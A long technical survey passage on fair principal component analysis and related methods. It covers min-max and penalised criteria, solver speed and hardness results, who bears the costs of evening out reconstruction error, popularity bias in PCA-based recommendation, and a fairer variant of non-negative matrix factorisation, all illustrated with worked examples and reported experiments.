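Sometimes a later step in the system fixes the number of dimensions, so the result can't have any extra. In that case, Tantipongpipat and colleagues run the algorithm with a lower target. If the formula allows $s$ extra dimensions, a target of $r-s$ guarantees a result with at most $r$. When the goal is to maximise the smallest variance kept for any group, they prove that this method achieves at least a fraction $1-s/r$ of the best possible value. With four groups and a rank of 10, for example, $s=1$, so the smallest variance kept for any group is at least 90% of the best possible.

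The proof scales the solution down, which reduces every group's kept variance by the same percentage. Excess loss does not scale this way. If a group's own best projection keeps a variance of 100 and the shared one keeps 99, a 10% cut in the kept variance raises the group's excess loss from 1 to 10.9. For excess loss, Tantipongpipat and colleagues offer a different rounding method, which limits how much loss it adds instead of guaranteeing a percentage.

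These limits describe the worst case. In tests on Taiwanese credit records with four and six groups, and on American income records with five racial groups, almost every solution had exactly the target rank, and the exceptions had one extra dimension. Each run took less than half a second on the credit data (23 columns) and 10 to 15 seconds on the income data (59 columns). The number of people hardly affects these times, because the solver uses only each group's covariance matrix.

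### Fair PCA as ordinary PCA with different weights

There is another way to see what these algorithms do. The largest of several losses is also the largest weighted average of them, since putting all the weight on the worst-off group gives its loss exactly. We can therefore think of the problem as a contest in which one side picks the projection to make the weighted average small, and the other side picks the weights to make it large. In the relaxed problem, it makes no difference which side goes first. If the weights $w_a$ come first, the best reply is ordinary PCA on the reweighted covariance matrix

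$$M(w)=\sum_a w_a\Sigma_a .$$

Xu and colleagues prove when this is enough to solve the original problem. They study a criterion that adds a penalty for the worst group's excess loss to the average error, and that approaches min-max fair PCA as the penalty grows. If there is a gap between the $r$-th and $(r+1)$-th eigenvalues of the reweighted matrix at the best weights, the relaxed solution is unique and is a true projection, and ordinary PCA on that matrix finds it.

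Reweighting works in the following example. Suppose the two columns have variances of 3 and 1 in both groups, with a covariance of 1 in A and −1 in B. A's best direction slopes upwards and B's slopes downwards by the same angle. If A makes up 80% of the data, ordinary PCA chooses a direction closer to A's, and the excess losses are about 0.04 for A and 1.07 for B. With equal weights, the covariances cancel and the reweighted matrix has eigenvalues of 3 and 1. PCA then keeps the first column, and both groups have an excess loss of about 0.41.

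The other two-group example shows how it can fail. The best weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which produce the tie described earlier, where the reweighted matrix is 2.8 times the identity and PCA can return any direction. Every direction also has the same weighted average loss, 1.2. Keeping the first column gives losses of 0 for A and 2 for B, keeping the second gives 3 and 0, and only a direction with a squared cosine of 0.6 gives both groups 1.2. The weights only identify a set of tied directions, so the algorithm still has to compare the groups' losses to choose among them.

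Real data rarely produce an exact tie, but a near-tie can also cause problems. If we give the two columns a covariance of 0.01 in group A, the tie disappears and each weight has its own best direction. Raising A's weight from 0.4003 to 0.4021 then moves the squared cosine from 0.6 to 0.9. A solver that only approximates the weights can therefore return a projection far from the fair one.

The approximate method that Samadi and colleagues used starts with equal weights, runs PCA, raises the weights of the groups with larger losses, and repeats. After many rounds, it averages the projections. Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove that the error of this average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. In the two-group example, though, each round's projection keeps either the first column or the second, and the average of these projections is the matrix with eigenvalues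 of 0.6 and 0.4, which again isn't a projection.

### A faster method for two groups

With two groups, the weights depend on a single number, A's weight $w$, since B's is $1-w$. *Hidden Convexity of Fair PCA and Fast Solver via Eigenvalue Optimization* uses this to avoid semidefinite programming altogether. For any $w$, the lowest weighted average of the two excess losses is

$$g(w)=wV_A+(1-w)V_B-\bigl(\text{the sum of the } r \text{ largest eigenvalues of } w\Sigma_A+(1-w)\Sigma_B\bigr).$$

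This function has only one peak, so a standard one-dimensional search finds it quickly. In the two-group example, $g$ rises as $3w$ until $w=0.4$ and then falls as $2-2w$. Its peak is 1.2, which is each group's excess loss under the fair projection.

The "hidden convexity" in the title explains why the peak gives the exact answer. We can plot each projection as a point, with A's excess loss on one axis and B's on the other. When the data have more than two columns, these points fill a convex region of the plane, even though the projections do not form a convex set. Each group's own PCA brings its excess loss to zero, so the region touches both axes and must cross the diagonal where the losses are equal. The lowest point of the region on that diagonal is the fair solution. The paper covers data with only two columns in a separate argument.

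If eigenvalues tie at the best weight, the method searches among the tied directions. It starts from the one that favours A most and turns towards the one that favours B most until the two groups' losses match. The researchers never needed this step in their experiments.

They timed the method on four data sets, including Labeled Faces in the Wild. On these photographs, at rank 50, it took 6.68 seconds, compared with 53.99 for the code by Samadi and colleagues and 4.82 for ordinary PCA. Across their tests it was between 5% and 86% slower than ordinary PCA. With the new method, the groups' losses agreed to within one part in 100,000. With the older code they differed by much more, and the answer sometimes had more dimensions than the target, which is expected because that code averages projections.

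### Does the shortcut extend to three groups?

According to the concluding remarks of *Hidden Convexity*, the method extends naturally to three groups, because the region of possible losses is still convex when the data have more than two columns. With four or more groups, the region is no longer convex.

The claim for three groups seems to conflict with the example in the table above. If the region of losses were convex, relaxing the problem could not lower the smallest achievable worst-group loss, but in the example that loss falls from about 1.30 for true projections to 1.06 for the relaxed problem. An obvious explanation is that the example has only two columns, so the claim does not cover it.

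That explanation isn't enough. Suppose we add a third column with the same value for everyone. No group gains anything from a direction that uses this column, so the best projection still has a worst loss of 1.30, and the relaxed problem still reaches 1.06. The gap is unchanged with three columns, so the claim cannot hold for ordinary projections of rank 1.

Convexity does hold for three matrices if a direction may have complex entries, and in this example a complex direction reaches 1.06. But the real and imaginary parts of a complex direction are two ordinary directions, so applying it to real data amounts to keeping an extra dimension. This is consistent with the proof by Tantipongpipat and colleagues that three groups need at most one extra dimension. For now, the fast method has a sound guarantee only for two groups.

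### Finding components one at a time

In ordinary PCA, the best plane contains the best line, the best three-dimensional space contains the best plane, and so on. An analyst can therefore compute ten components and later drop the last five. With min-max fair PCA, the best projection at rank 5 may not lie inside the best one at rank 10, so the analyst has to solve the problem again for rank 5.

*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) restores the property by building the projection one direction at a time. Its algorithm finds the direction with the smallest worst-group excess loss, removes that direction from every group's data, and repeats the search on what remains. With two groups, it solves each step exactly by searching over one weight. With more groups, it uses an approximate method that came close to the theoretical optimum in the paper's tests.

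At each step, the method measures how much worse each group does than the best it could do on the remaining data. With two groups, it makes the sum of these losses equal for both. This sum is different from excess loss at the final rank. Adding a third column to the two-group example, with a variance of 0 in A and 3 in B, shows the difference. The first step picks the same sloping direction as before, with a loss of 1.2 for each group. The best remaining direction for both groups is then the one that completes the plane of the first two columns, so the second step adds no loss and the sum is 1.2 for each group.

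But the projection now keeps the first two columns in full. That is A's best plane, so A has no excess loss, but B's best plane is the second and third columns, so B has an excess loss of 1. The best projection of rank 2 would give both groups an excess loss of 0.8. Matakos and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and prefer their own measure because it is compatible with nested components.

Their formulas also use each group's total variance instead of its average per person. If the groups differ in size, these totals need to be divided by group size first. Otherwise the method will equalise total losses, which leaves the smaller group with a larger loss per person.

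The method is much faster than semidefinite programming on most data. It found eight components in 1.28 seconds on juvenile recidivism records from Catalonia, while the algorithm by Tantipongpipat and colleagues took 357.59 seconds. It was slower on credit records with only 25 columns, taking 0.23 seconds compared with 0.08.

### Joint diagonalisation

*Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* instead uses one set of perpendicular directions, chosen to make both groups' covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible, so that the data's coordinates along these directions are nearly uncorrelated within each group. The paper argues that if both matrices become exactly diagonal, the groups have equal excess losses.

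That result is of little use for reducing dimensions because it concerns the full set of directions, and a projection that keeps every direction has no loss for any group. The difficulty arises when the analyst has to drop some. In the two-group example, both matrices are already diagonal, so the method leaves the columns unchanged. It can keep either column, but not the mixture of the two that gives the fair direction.

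The experiments do not settle the matter either, because none of the reported results measures how the loss divides between the groups. They cover the overall reconstruction error, the variance kept, and the distance between the groups' averages after projection, which relates to hiding group membership. The method took 5.2 seconds on a large set of diabetes records, compared with 136.7 seconds for the algorithm by Samadi and colleagues. However, the researchers' ordinary PCA took 17.1 seconds on the same records, so some of the difference probably comes from how they programmed each method.

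### From a sample to the population

All of these algorithms treat the covariance matrices as known, but in practice analysts estimate them from a sample. Fries and colleagues prove that the estimated solution approaches the true one as the sample grows. According to Xu and colleagues, this result covers excess loss but requires the true solution to be unique.

The two-group example fails that requirement. A direction with a squared cosine of 0.6 can slope upwards or downwards, and each group's loss is 1.2 either way. Two large samples from the same population could therefore produce different projections. The groups' losses would be almost the same in both, but an individual's projected value could differ greatly.

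Xu and colleagues also show that, with an eigenvalue gap and a stronger version of their condition, the error in the estimated projection shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The numbers of columns, dimensions and groups must stay fixed, but the best weights don't have to be unique.

They also describe an algorithm by Wang and colleagues (2026), with limits on both the sampling error and the error from stopping the computation early. It uses Mirror-Prox, a general method for problems in which one side minimises and the other maximises. Each round takes a trial step for both sides, recalculates the slopes there, and uses them for the actual step, which reduces oscillation. Wang and colleagues designed the algorithm to maximise the smallest variance kept for any group, then extended it to excess loss.

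### Why many groups make the problem hard

Tantipongpipat and colleagues prove that maximising the smallest variance kept for any group is NP-hard, even at rank 1, if the number of groups can grow with the data. An efficient exact algorithm would therefore also solve a large class of problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution (the conjecture that P does not equal NP).

The proof translates a known hard problem, MAX-CUT, into fair PCA. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. Each of the network's $n$ points becomes a column. Two groups per point force the direction to give every column the same squared weight, $1/n$, so only the signs of the weights can vary. Each sign determines which of the two sets the point belongs to. One more group encodes the links. A direction that keeps enough variance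 for all $2n+1$ groups exists only if the network can be divided with enough links running between the sets.

This construction needs more than twice as many groups as columns, far more than in a comparison of men and women or of five ethnic groups. Tantipongpipat and colleagues also show that an exact algorithm can run in polynomial time if the number of groups and the rank are both fixed, but its running time grows so quickly with the rank that the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

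Song, Vakilian and colleagues (2024), in *On Socially Fair Low-Rank Approximation and Column Subset Selection*, prove a stronger result for the worst raw error. Finding a solution whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible is NP-hard, however large the factor. They derive this from the problem of fitting a flat surface to a set of points to minimize the largest distance from any point, which is the special case of fair PCA in which every person is a separate group.

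This is consistent with the guarantee of 90% of the best kept variance for four groups and a rank of 10, because that guarantee applies to kept variance rather than error. Suppose each group has a total variance of 100, and the best projection keeps 99 for the worst-off group, leaving an error of 1. An algorithm that keeps 90% of that 99 keeps 89.1 and leaves an error of 10.9, almost eleven times the best possible. If the best projection kept all 100, its error would be zero, and the algorithm's error of 10 would exceed any multiple of it. When the data compress well, a good guarantee for kept variance can therefore provide almost no guarantee for error relative to the best possible.

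The variance guarantee also weakens as the number of groups grows. With 200 groups, the formula allows up to 18 extra dimensions, so there is no guarantee at a rank of 10.

Song and colleagues also proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, any constant-factor approximation needs a running time that grows exponentially with some power of the rank. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, cannot be solved in less than exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a computer-checked proof, described in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The conditional proof is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to believe the bound. The refutation does not by itself provide a faster algorithm for fair low-rank approximation.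 The NP-hardness result does not depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open.

One way around the hardness is to allow both a larger error and more dimensions. Song and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that does this, and use it as a starting point for selecting columns. Its guarantees are loose, since the number of dimensions can exceed the target by a factor that grows with the number of columns, and the error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with the number of columns, the rank and the number of groups. On the Taiwanese credit records, the algorithm sometimes had a lower worst-group error than ordinary PCA even with no extra dimensions. Matakos and colleagues found it the fastest method on most of their ten data sets, never taking more than 0.2 seconds. But on the COMPAS criminal-justice records, its raw errors were higher than those of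 their own method, even though it was designed to reduce raw error.

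## What evening out reconstruction error costs, and who pays

Ordinary PCA minimises the average error, so switching to another projection of the same rank to reduce one group's error always increases the error of at least one other group. The size of that increase depends on how much the designer evens out the errors.

### A penalty on the worst loss

The penalised criterion of Xu and colleagues covers the options between ordinary PCA and min-max fair PCA. It selects the projection that minimises

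$$R(P)+\lambda B(P),$$

where $R(P)$ is the average error, $B(P)$ is the largest excess loss of any group, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that the designer sets. The penalty acts as a price. At $\lambda=0.1$, a change of projection is worth making if it adds less than 0.1 to the average error for each unit it takes off the worst loss.

The first improvements can be almost free. Ordinary PCA sits at the bottom of the average-error curve, where the curve is flat, so turning the projection by a small angle raises the average error only in proportion to the square of that angle. The worst-off group's error usually has a slope at the same point, so it falls in proportion to the angle itself. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a small penalty,

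$$\text{worst loss falls by about } 2\zeta\lambda,\qquad \text{average error rises by about } \zeta\lambda^2,$$

where $\zeta$ depends on the covariance matrices.

In one of their examples, two groups of equal size have two columns each. The first group has variances of 2 and 2 and a covariance of 1, and the second has variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1. PCA keeps the first column, which gives an average error of 1.5 and excess losses of 1 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. Here $\zeta$ is two-thirds. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the worst loss by 0.13 and adds 0.007 to the average error. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 about doubles the reduction in the worst loss, to 0.26, but almost quadruples the added error, to 0.025.

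### When a small penalty changes nothing

In the two-group example from the earlier sections, with variances of 4 and 1 in A and 2 and 4 in B, the columns are uncorrelated in B, so B's error is also flat at the PCA direction. A small turn then lowers B's error and raises the overall error, and both changes grow with the square of the angle, so the reduction is no longer much larger than the increase.

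Here $c$ is again the squared cosine of the angle to the first axis. When $c$ is above 0.6, B has the worst loss, $2c$, and the criterion is $3-0.5c+2\lambda c$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.25, this is lowest at $c=1$, which is ordinary PCA. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, the solution jumps to $c=0.6$, the worst loss drops from 2 to 1.2, and the average error rises from 2.5 to 2.7.

An analyst who tried penalties up to 0.2 and saw no change might wrongly conclude that PCA was already as fair as possible. That conclusion would be correct in the example where both groups have variances of 3 and 1 but opposite covariances. When those groups are equally large, PCA already gives the lowest possible worst loss, so no penalty has any effect.

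The jump also matters to a designer who wants to set a limit on the worst loss instead of choosing a penalty. For a limit of 1.6, the right projection has $c=0.8$ and an average error of 2.6. But no penalty makes it the only optimum, because at a penalty of exactly 0.25 every value of $c$ from 0.6 to 1 is equally good. The designer therefore has to add the limit to the optimisation as a constraint.

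### The cost in simulated data

Xu and colleagues simulated three groups with weights of 60%, 25% and 15% in the average, and reduced 30 columns to two dimensions. With samples of 300, 150 and 100 people, a penalty of 0.5 cut the worst excess loss from 6.977 to 4.127 (41%) and raised the average error by 0.794. When they added columns of pure noise to bring the total to 200, the worst excess loss fell by only 25.5%, and the increase in average error about doubled to 1.583. Tripling the samples brought the reduction back up to 39.3% and the increase in average error down to 0.982.

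Percentages can make the extra error from evening out look smaller than it is. The noise columns doubled this extra error, but they also raised the average error under ordinary PCA from 36 to 245, so the extra error fell from 2.2% to 0.6% of that average. As a share of the variance that two dimensions can keep, it rose from 5.7% to 11.4%.

Pushing too hard for fairness can also increase the worst loss when a group is small. In another simulation, with 135 people in one group and 15 in the other, min-max fair PCA raised the true worst loss from 2.847 to 4.126 because it relied heavily on a covariance matrix estimated from 15 people. A small fairness penalty of 0.025 lowered the worst loss to 2.721.

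### Who paid in the accelerometry study

The same paper includes a test on wrist-accelerometer recordings from a US health survey of 2011–2012. Each of the 6,055 participants had a daily activity profile of 288 five-minute averages. Xu and colleagues divided the participants into four equally weighted age groups and reduced the profiles to two dimensions, which kept about 45% of the variance. For each of 30 random splits, they fitted each projection on 80% of the participants and measured the losses on the rest.

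With a penalty of 0.1, the median fall in the held-out worst loss was 18.54%, for a median rise of 0.053% in average error. The worst loss fell in 29 of the 30 splits. The median excess losses by age were:

| Age group | Ordinary PCA | Penalty of 0.1 | Median change within a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 291.3 | 237.1 | −53.8 |
| 18–39 | 150.5 | 179.0 | +23.6 |
| 40–64 | 84.7 | 108.1 | +21.6 |
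| 65 and over | 132.3 | 149.9 | +18.0 |

Loss fell by about 54 for the youngest group and rose for each of the other three, by about 63 in total. The 0.053% is small partly because it is a net figure, in which the fall offsets most of the rise. Excess loss rose by roughly a quarter for people aged 40 to 64, but they remained the best-served group.

Larger penalties brought diminishing returns:

| Penalty | Fall in worst loss, training data | Fall in worst loss, held-out data | Rise in average error, held-out data |
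|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.72% | 18.54% | 0.053% |
| 0.2 | 38.15% | 24.75% | 0.153% |
| 0.4 | 39.82% | 24.89% | 0.180% |
| Min-max | 41.52% | 23.25% | 0.243% |

Min-max fair PCA did best on the data used to fit it, but on new people it did slightly worse than a penalty of 0.4 and involved a larger trade-off.

The percentage reduction is also a poor guide to how well the worst-off group ends up. When Xu and colleagues weighted the age groups by size, the median reduction at a penalty of 0.1 was only 16.62%. Yet the worst loss ended up lower, at 225.52 compared with 238.97, because it was already lower under ordinary PCA with those weights.

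These methods help whichever group has the largest excess loss, which may not be a socially disadvantaged group. *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis* (Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary PCA served women better than men in US census records, so evening out the losses would help men and make the results worse for women. But the paper's formula adds up each group's losses instead of averaging them per person, and the data contain 22,013 men and 10,548 women, so some of the difference may reflect group size.

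### The levelling-down objection

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise fairness methods for levelling down, which means closing a gap by making better-served groups, or even everyone, worse off. They mainly object to harming one group without helping another. For example, a cancer-screening system could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves better. They argue that levelling down in this way shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and defeats the purpose of equality law, which is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups.

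The levelling-down objection clearly applies to methods that minimise the gap between groups. Even Pelegrina and Duarte's capped method allows some levelling down, since the better-served group's error can rise as far as the cap without any benefit to the other group.

The objection is much weaker against the penalised criterion. If another projection reduced one group's error without increasing any other group's, it would have a lower average error and no higher worst loss, so it would score better on the criterion. Min-max fair PCA lacks this guarantee when there are three or more groups, because its objective depends only on the worst-off group.

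*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) discusses the max-min principle, which accepts inequality when it benefits the worst-off group. The paper notes that earlier work does not explain why the principle should apply to groups rather than individuals. The distinction matters for PCA because a group's average loss can fall while reconstruction gets worse for some of its members. Someone in a well-served group may also have a larger error than most people in the worst-served one.

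Another proposal, in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), is to combine equality with a baseline, so that no group is worse off than it would have been without any fairness requirement. At a fixed rank, this would rule out every attempt to help a group that ordinary PCA serves badly, because another group always loses. The designer would have to add dimensions. Keeping all of PCA's directions and adding one chosen for the worst-served group reduces that group's error without increasing any other group's. The records are then longer, and whoever stores and processes them bears the cost.

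Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up", in which designers set a minimum standard that the system must meet for every group. For PCA, a designer could set a maximum acceptable raw error and add dimensions until every group is below it.

Equality itself may matter more when people compete. Suppose a lender ranks applicants by predicted repayment, and the representation is less informative for one group. Predictions for that group will bunch around its average, so its best applicants may lose out to weaker ones from other groups. Making the other groups' data equally uninformative would improve those applicants' chances, but the lender would make more bad loans.

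### Methods that offer several trade-offs

Some researchers look for Pareto-optimal solutions, which can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The user then chooses among them, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance how much overall error to accept in exchange for more equal error across groups.

The result depends on which objectives are chosen. Kamani and colleagues recommend using the total error and the difference in excess loss between each pair of groups. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the projection to improve at least one of these objectives without worsening the others, and stops when it can find no such change. Different starting points can lead to different trade-offs.

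With these objectives, a Pareto-optimal solution can leave every group worse off than another solution would. In the earlier example, the best direction gave three groups excess losses of 0.34, 1.30 and 1.30. If we add an uncorrelated third column, with a variance of 0.382 in the third group and 0 in the other two, keeping only that column gives every group an excess loss of 2.62. All three groups would be better off with the old direction, but only the new column makes their losses exactly equal, so keeping it is Pareto-optimal. Another version in the same paper avoids this problem by using each group's own excess loss as an objective.

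Pelegrina, Brotto and colleagues (2020), in *A novel multi-objective-based approach to analyze trade-offs*, weigh the overall error against the squared gap in raw errors. They choose from the components that ordinary PCA has found, perhaps taking the first, third and sixth instead of the first three. This makes the method easy to add to an existing system but limits what it can achieve. In the two-group example at rank 1, it can keep the first column, with raw errors of 1 and 4, or the second, with errors of 4 and 2. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, but they leave a gap that a sloping direction would close. This is the method that nearly closed the gap in the Taiwanese credit records by raising both groups' errors.

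### A separate projection for each group

If each group in the two-group example had its own projection, group A would keep the first column and group B the second, leaving raw errors of 1 and 2. The average error would be 1.5, compared with 2.5 for ordinary PCA and 2.7 for min-max fair PCA.

Kamani and colleagues reject this option partly because a small group may have too few records for a reliable projection of its own. Like Samadi and colleagues, they also have ethical and legal concerns. Theirs are about disparate treatment, the term in US discrimination law for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. They cite other papers on this point and do not analyse the law themselves.

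Separate projections also create practical difficulties. They require a group label for every new person, while a shared projection requires labels only during fitting. The stored numbers also stop being comparable between groups. In the example, a value of 3 would be a position on the first column for someone in A and on the second for someone in B. A lender's model would need each person's group to interpret the value, so the separate treatment would extend to the lending decision. This matters less if the records are only being stored and reconstructed later.

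Shared projections can still require group labels. In the accelerometry study, Xu and colleagues subtracted each age group's average before projecting, so processing a new participant the same way would require knowing their age.

### Whether later decisions become fairer

Equalizing excess losses can make later predictions less equal. Suppose the amount people repay depends only on the first column of the two-group example. Ordinary PCA keeps that column, so the stored number predicts repayment perfectly in both groups. Min-max fair PCA stores a mixture of the two columns, which can explain 86% of the variation in repayment in A but only 43% in B, the group the method was supposed to help.

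If repayment depends only on the second column, the number stored by ordinary PCA does not help predict repayment in either group. The mixture explains 14% of the variation in repayment in group A and 57% in group B. Using the mixture therefore improves predictions for both groups, but it still creates a gap between them.

Experiments that measure both reconstruction error and later decisions are hard to find. Kamani and colleagues reduced the US census records and the Taiwanese credit records to 10 dimensions, then trained a linear classifier to predict high income or default. On both data sets, the difference between men's and women's true-positive rates was smaller with their version of fair PCA than with ordinary PCA. They show this in a chart without giving the numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement could be due to chance.

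Medical imaging offers a more detailed but less direct test. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added realistic noise to chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, then restored the images with three kinds of neural network. They ran diagnostic models trained on the original images on the restored ones. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, the squared pixel error of the restored MRI scans rose more than tenfold, but the models' accuracy at outlining tumours changed by no more than about 3%. On the X-rays, squared error roughly doubled and diagnostic accuracy changed by about 1%.

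The effects on fairness were less consistent. Wohlrapp and colleagues measured the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates, for 12 X-ray findings and three restoration methods. The gap between the sexes changed by a statistically significant amount in 8 of these 36 combinations, and it widened in all 8. The gap between age groups changed significantly in 12, but it narrowed in 8 of them. Chance alone would produce about 2 significant results in 36. The researchers found no significant changes on the MRI scans.

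Most of the shifts were small compared with the diagnostic models' bias on the original images, although some reached about 5 percentage points. The study compares diagnosis with image quality for all patients together, so it cannot show whether the groups with the worst reconstructions also received the least accurate diagnoses. It does show that squared pixel error predicts diagnostic accuracy poorly. Wohlrapp and colleagues also retrained the restoration models so that every combination of age, sex and race appeared equally often, but this did little to reduce the bias in diagnosis.

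## Recommendations, parts-based factorisation, feature selection and nonlinear maps

In a recommendation system, a representation can reconstruct the data perfectly and still be useless. The system starts with a matrix that has one row per user and one column per item, such as a film or a musician. Each entry records how much the user played the item, or whether they rated it, and most entries are zero because most users have never tried most items. Collaborative filtering uses the preferences in the whole matrix to guess which untried items a user would like.

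Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023), in *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, examine PCA as a way of making these guesses. They apply it without subtracting the column averages. If $X_{ik}$ is user $i$'s entry for item $k$, the predicted score for item $j$ is

$$\hat X_{ij}=\sum_k P_{jk}X_{ik}.$$

The number $P_{jk}$ is how much liking item $k$ adds to the score of item $j$. The system then recommends the highest-scoring items that the user hasn't tried.

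### How PCA fails unpopular and popular items

Liu and colleagues tested PCA on the listening records of 1,867 users and 1,529 artists from the music site LastFM. They divided each user's play counts by their total so that heavy listeners did not dominate. As the number of dimensions increased, the overall error fell quickly at first and then more slowly, but the error for an individual artist stayed high until a particular number of dimensions and then dropped sharply. For the singer Claudia Leitte, the drop came only after more than 1,000 dimensions. The most popular tenth of artists needed 78 dimensions on average to halve their error, while the least popular tenth needed 455. A system that keeps a few dozen dimensions therefore loses most of the information about users' listening to unpopular artists.

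Popular artists have a different problem. PCA may give one of them almost a whole dimension, so that $P_{jj}$ is close to 1 and the artist's score depends almost entirely on how much the user already plays that artist. The reconstruction is then nearly perfect. But anyone who has never played the artist gets a score near zero, whatever else they like, so the scores cannot be used to choose which new listeners to recommend the artist to.

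A property of projections connects these two failures:

$$\sum_{k\neq j}P_{jk}^2=P_{jj}(1-P_{jj}).$$

The left side measures how much the score for item $j$ draws on other items. It is zero when the projection leaves the item out ($P_{jj}=0$) and when the item has a dimension to itself ($P_{jj}=1$).

Liu and colleagues prove that both failures occur together in a simplified model where each unpopular item has a limited number of fans, the number of users grows faster than the number of items, and the popular items are not too similar to one another. If the rank equals the number of popular items, the projection approaches a matrix with $P_{jj}=1$ for each popular item and zeros everywhere else. The proof does not cover smaller ranks, where PCA has fewer dimensions than there are popular items and some of those items would have to share dimensions.

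An item's popularity here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in its column. On LastFM, an artist who makes up 40% of the listening for each of ten people is more popular by this measure than one who makes up 2% for each of a thousand.

### Item-Weighted PCA

Their remedy, Item-Weighted PCA, gives less popular items more weight. It looks for the projection of rank $r$ that maximises

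$$\sum_j w_j\,\langle X_{\cdot j},\hat X_{\cdot j}\rangle,\qquad w_j=p_j^{\gamma},$$

where $X_{\cdot j}$ is the column for item $j$, $p_j$ is its popularity, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high score for an item that a user likes therefore counts for more if the item is unpopular. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary PCA. Liu and colleagues use $\gamma=-1$, a compromise between ordinary PCA and the common practice of dividing each column by its popularity before running PCA. They construct an example in which ordinary PCA keeps only the popular items, the common practice keeps only the unpopular ones, and their method divides the dimensions equally.

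They solve the problem by semidefinite programming, with a running time that can grow as the 5.5th power of the number of items, and leave faster methods to future work. A faster method follows from their formula. With $C=X^{\top}X$ and the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the objective equals $\operatorname{tr}(MP)$ for $M=\tfrac12(DC+CD)$. The best projection is therefore onto the $r$ leading eigenvectors of $M$, which takes a single eigenvector calculation, as in ordinary PCA.

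At rank 30, the method reduced the average of the largest tenth of the $P_{jj}$ values by 24.3% on LastFM and 52.1% on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Liu and colleagues also hid a fifth of the interactions and measured the share that appeared in each user's top 20 recommendations. At rank 32, this share was 51.7% higher than with ordinary PCA on LastFM and 16% higher on MovieLens. Dividing the columns by popularity reduced specialisation further but produced worse recommendations, possibly because it gives unpopular items too much weight.

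### From items to groups of users

These results concern items, and whether they matter for groups of people depends on which items each group prefers. Liu and colleagues suggest that PCA harms users with niche tastes, and may harm a minority group if its members mostly choose less popular content, but they did not compare demographic groups.

The suggestion is plausible when a small group likes items that few others do. PCA may then drop those items' columns, leaving the group with a high excess loss. Weighting the items would help this group without requiring a record of who belongs to it.

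But a minority group can also be the one that prefers popular items. Suppose 200 minority users all play the same artist, while 800 majority users are split evenly among 80 other artists, with ten listeners each. Rank-1 PCA keeps the minority's artist and loses everything about the majority, so giving more weight to unpopular artists would favour the majority. And if every group has the same mixture of popular and niche tastes, item weights could improve everyone's recommendations without changing the gap between groups. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing recommendation quality by group.

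### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a data matrix $X$ by a product $WH$ of two matrices with no negative entries. For a collection of documents, each row of $H$ is a topic, represented as a list of weighted words, and each row of $W$ gives the amount of each topic in one document. Because nothing can be subtracted, the method builds every record by adding parts, which often makes the parts easier to interpret than principal components.

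Kassab, George and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, adapt the min-max approach to this method. All groups share the topics $H$, and each group $a$ has its own rows $X_a$ and $W_a$. The objective is

$$\min_{W,H\ge 0}\;\max_a\;\frac{\lVert X_a-W_aH\rVert-E_a}{\lVert X_a\rVert},$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $E_a$ is the error of ordinary NMF fitted to group $a$ alone. This is similar to excess loss, but it uses unsquared errors and divides by the size of the group's data.

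The largest difference from PCA is in $E_a$. A single eigenvector calculation gives the lowest possible PCA error for a group, but finding the best NMF is NP-hard. Kassab and colleagues therefore run an ordinary NMF algorithm five times from random starting points and average the errors. This average can exceed the lowest possible error by enough to make a group's loss negative. At rank 10 on a set of heart-disease records, the loss was consistently negative for both groups. A group's part of the shared solution is a valid NMF of that group's data, so a negative loss means the separate runs missed a better solution. Two groups with equal losses may therefore differ in how much they actually give up by sharing topics.

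### Two update schemes

Kassab and colleagues offer two ways to find $W$ and $H$. One is alternating minimisation, which holds $W$ fixed and finds the topics $H$ with the smallest worst-group loss, then holds $H$ fixed and finds the best $W_a$ for each group separately. Each step is a convex problem, so the worst-group loss never increases, though the result may be only a local optimum.

The multiplicative scheme is faster than alternating minimisation but was less reliable on simulated data. Ordinary NMF can update the topics by multiplying each entry of $H$ by the matching entry of $W^{\top}X$ divided by that of $W^{\top}WH$. These ratios are never negative, so the topics stay non-negative. The fairer version counts how many rounds each group has had the largest loss, scales that group's rows by its count and by the size of its data, and then applies the usual update. Using only the group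 with the largest current loss made the losses oscillate without converging. On the larger of two real data sets, alternating minimisation could take more than an hour, while the multiplicative scheme never took more than 129 seconds.

### Who ends up worse off

One simulation had two groups of 500 records, one built from six topics and the other from three, with no columns in common. After the researchers' rescaling, each topic in the simpler group accounted for twice as much of the data as each topic in the other. The best ordinary NMF with six topics therefore captures all three of the simpler group's topics but only three of the other group's six. The fairer version brought the two errors close together at this rank, but only by raising the simpler group's error.

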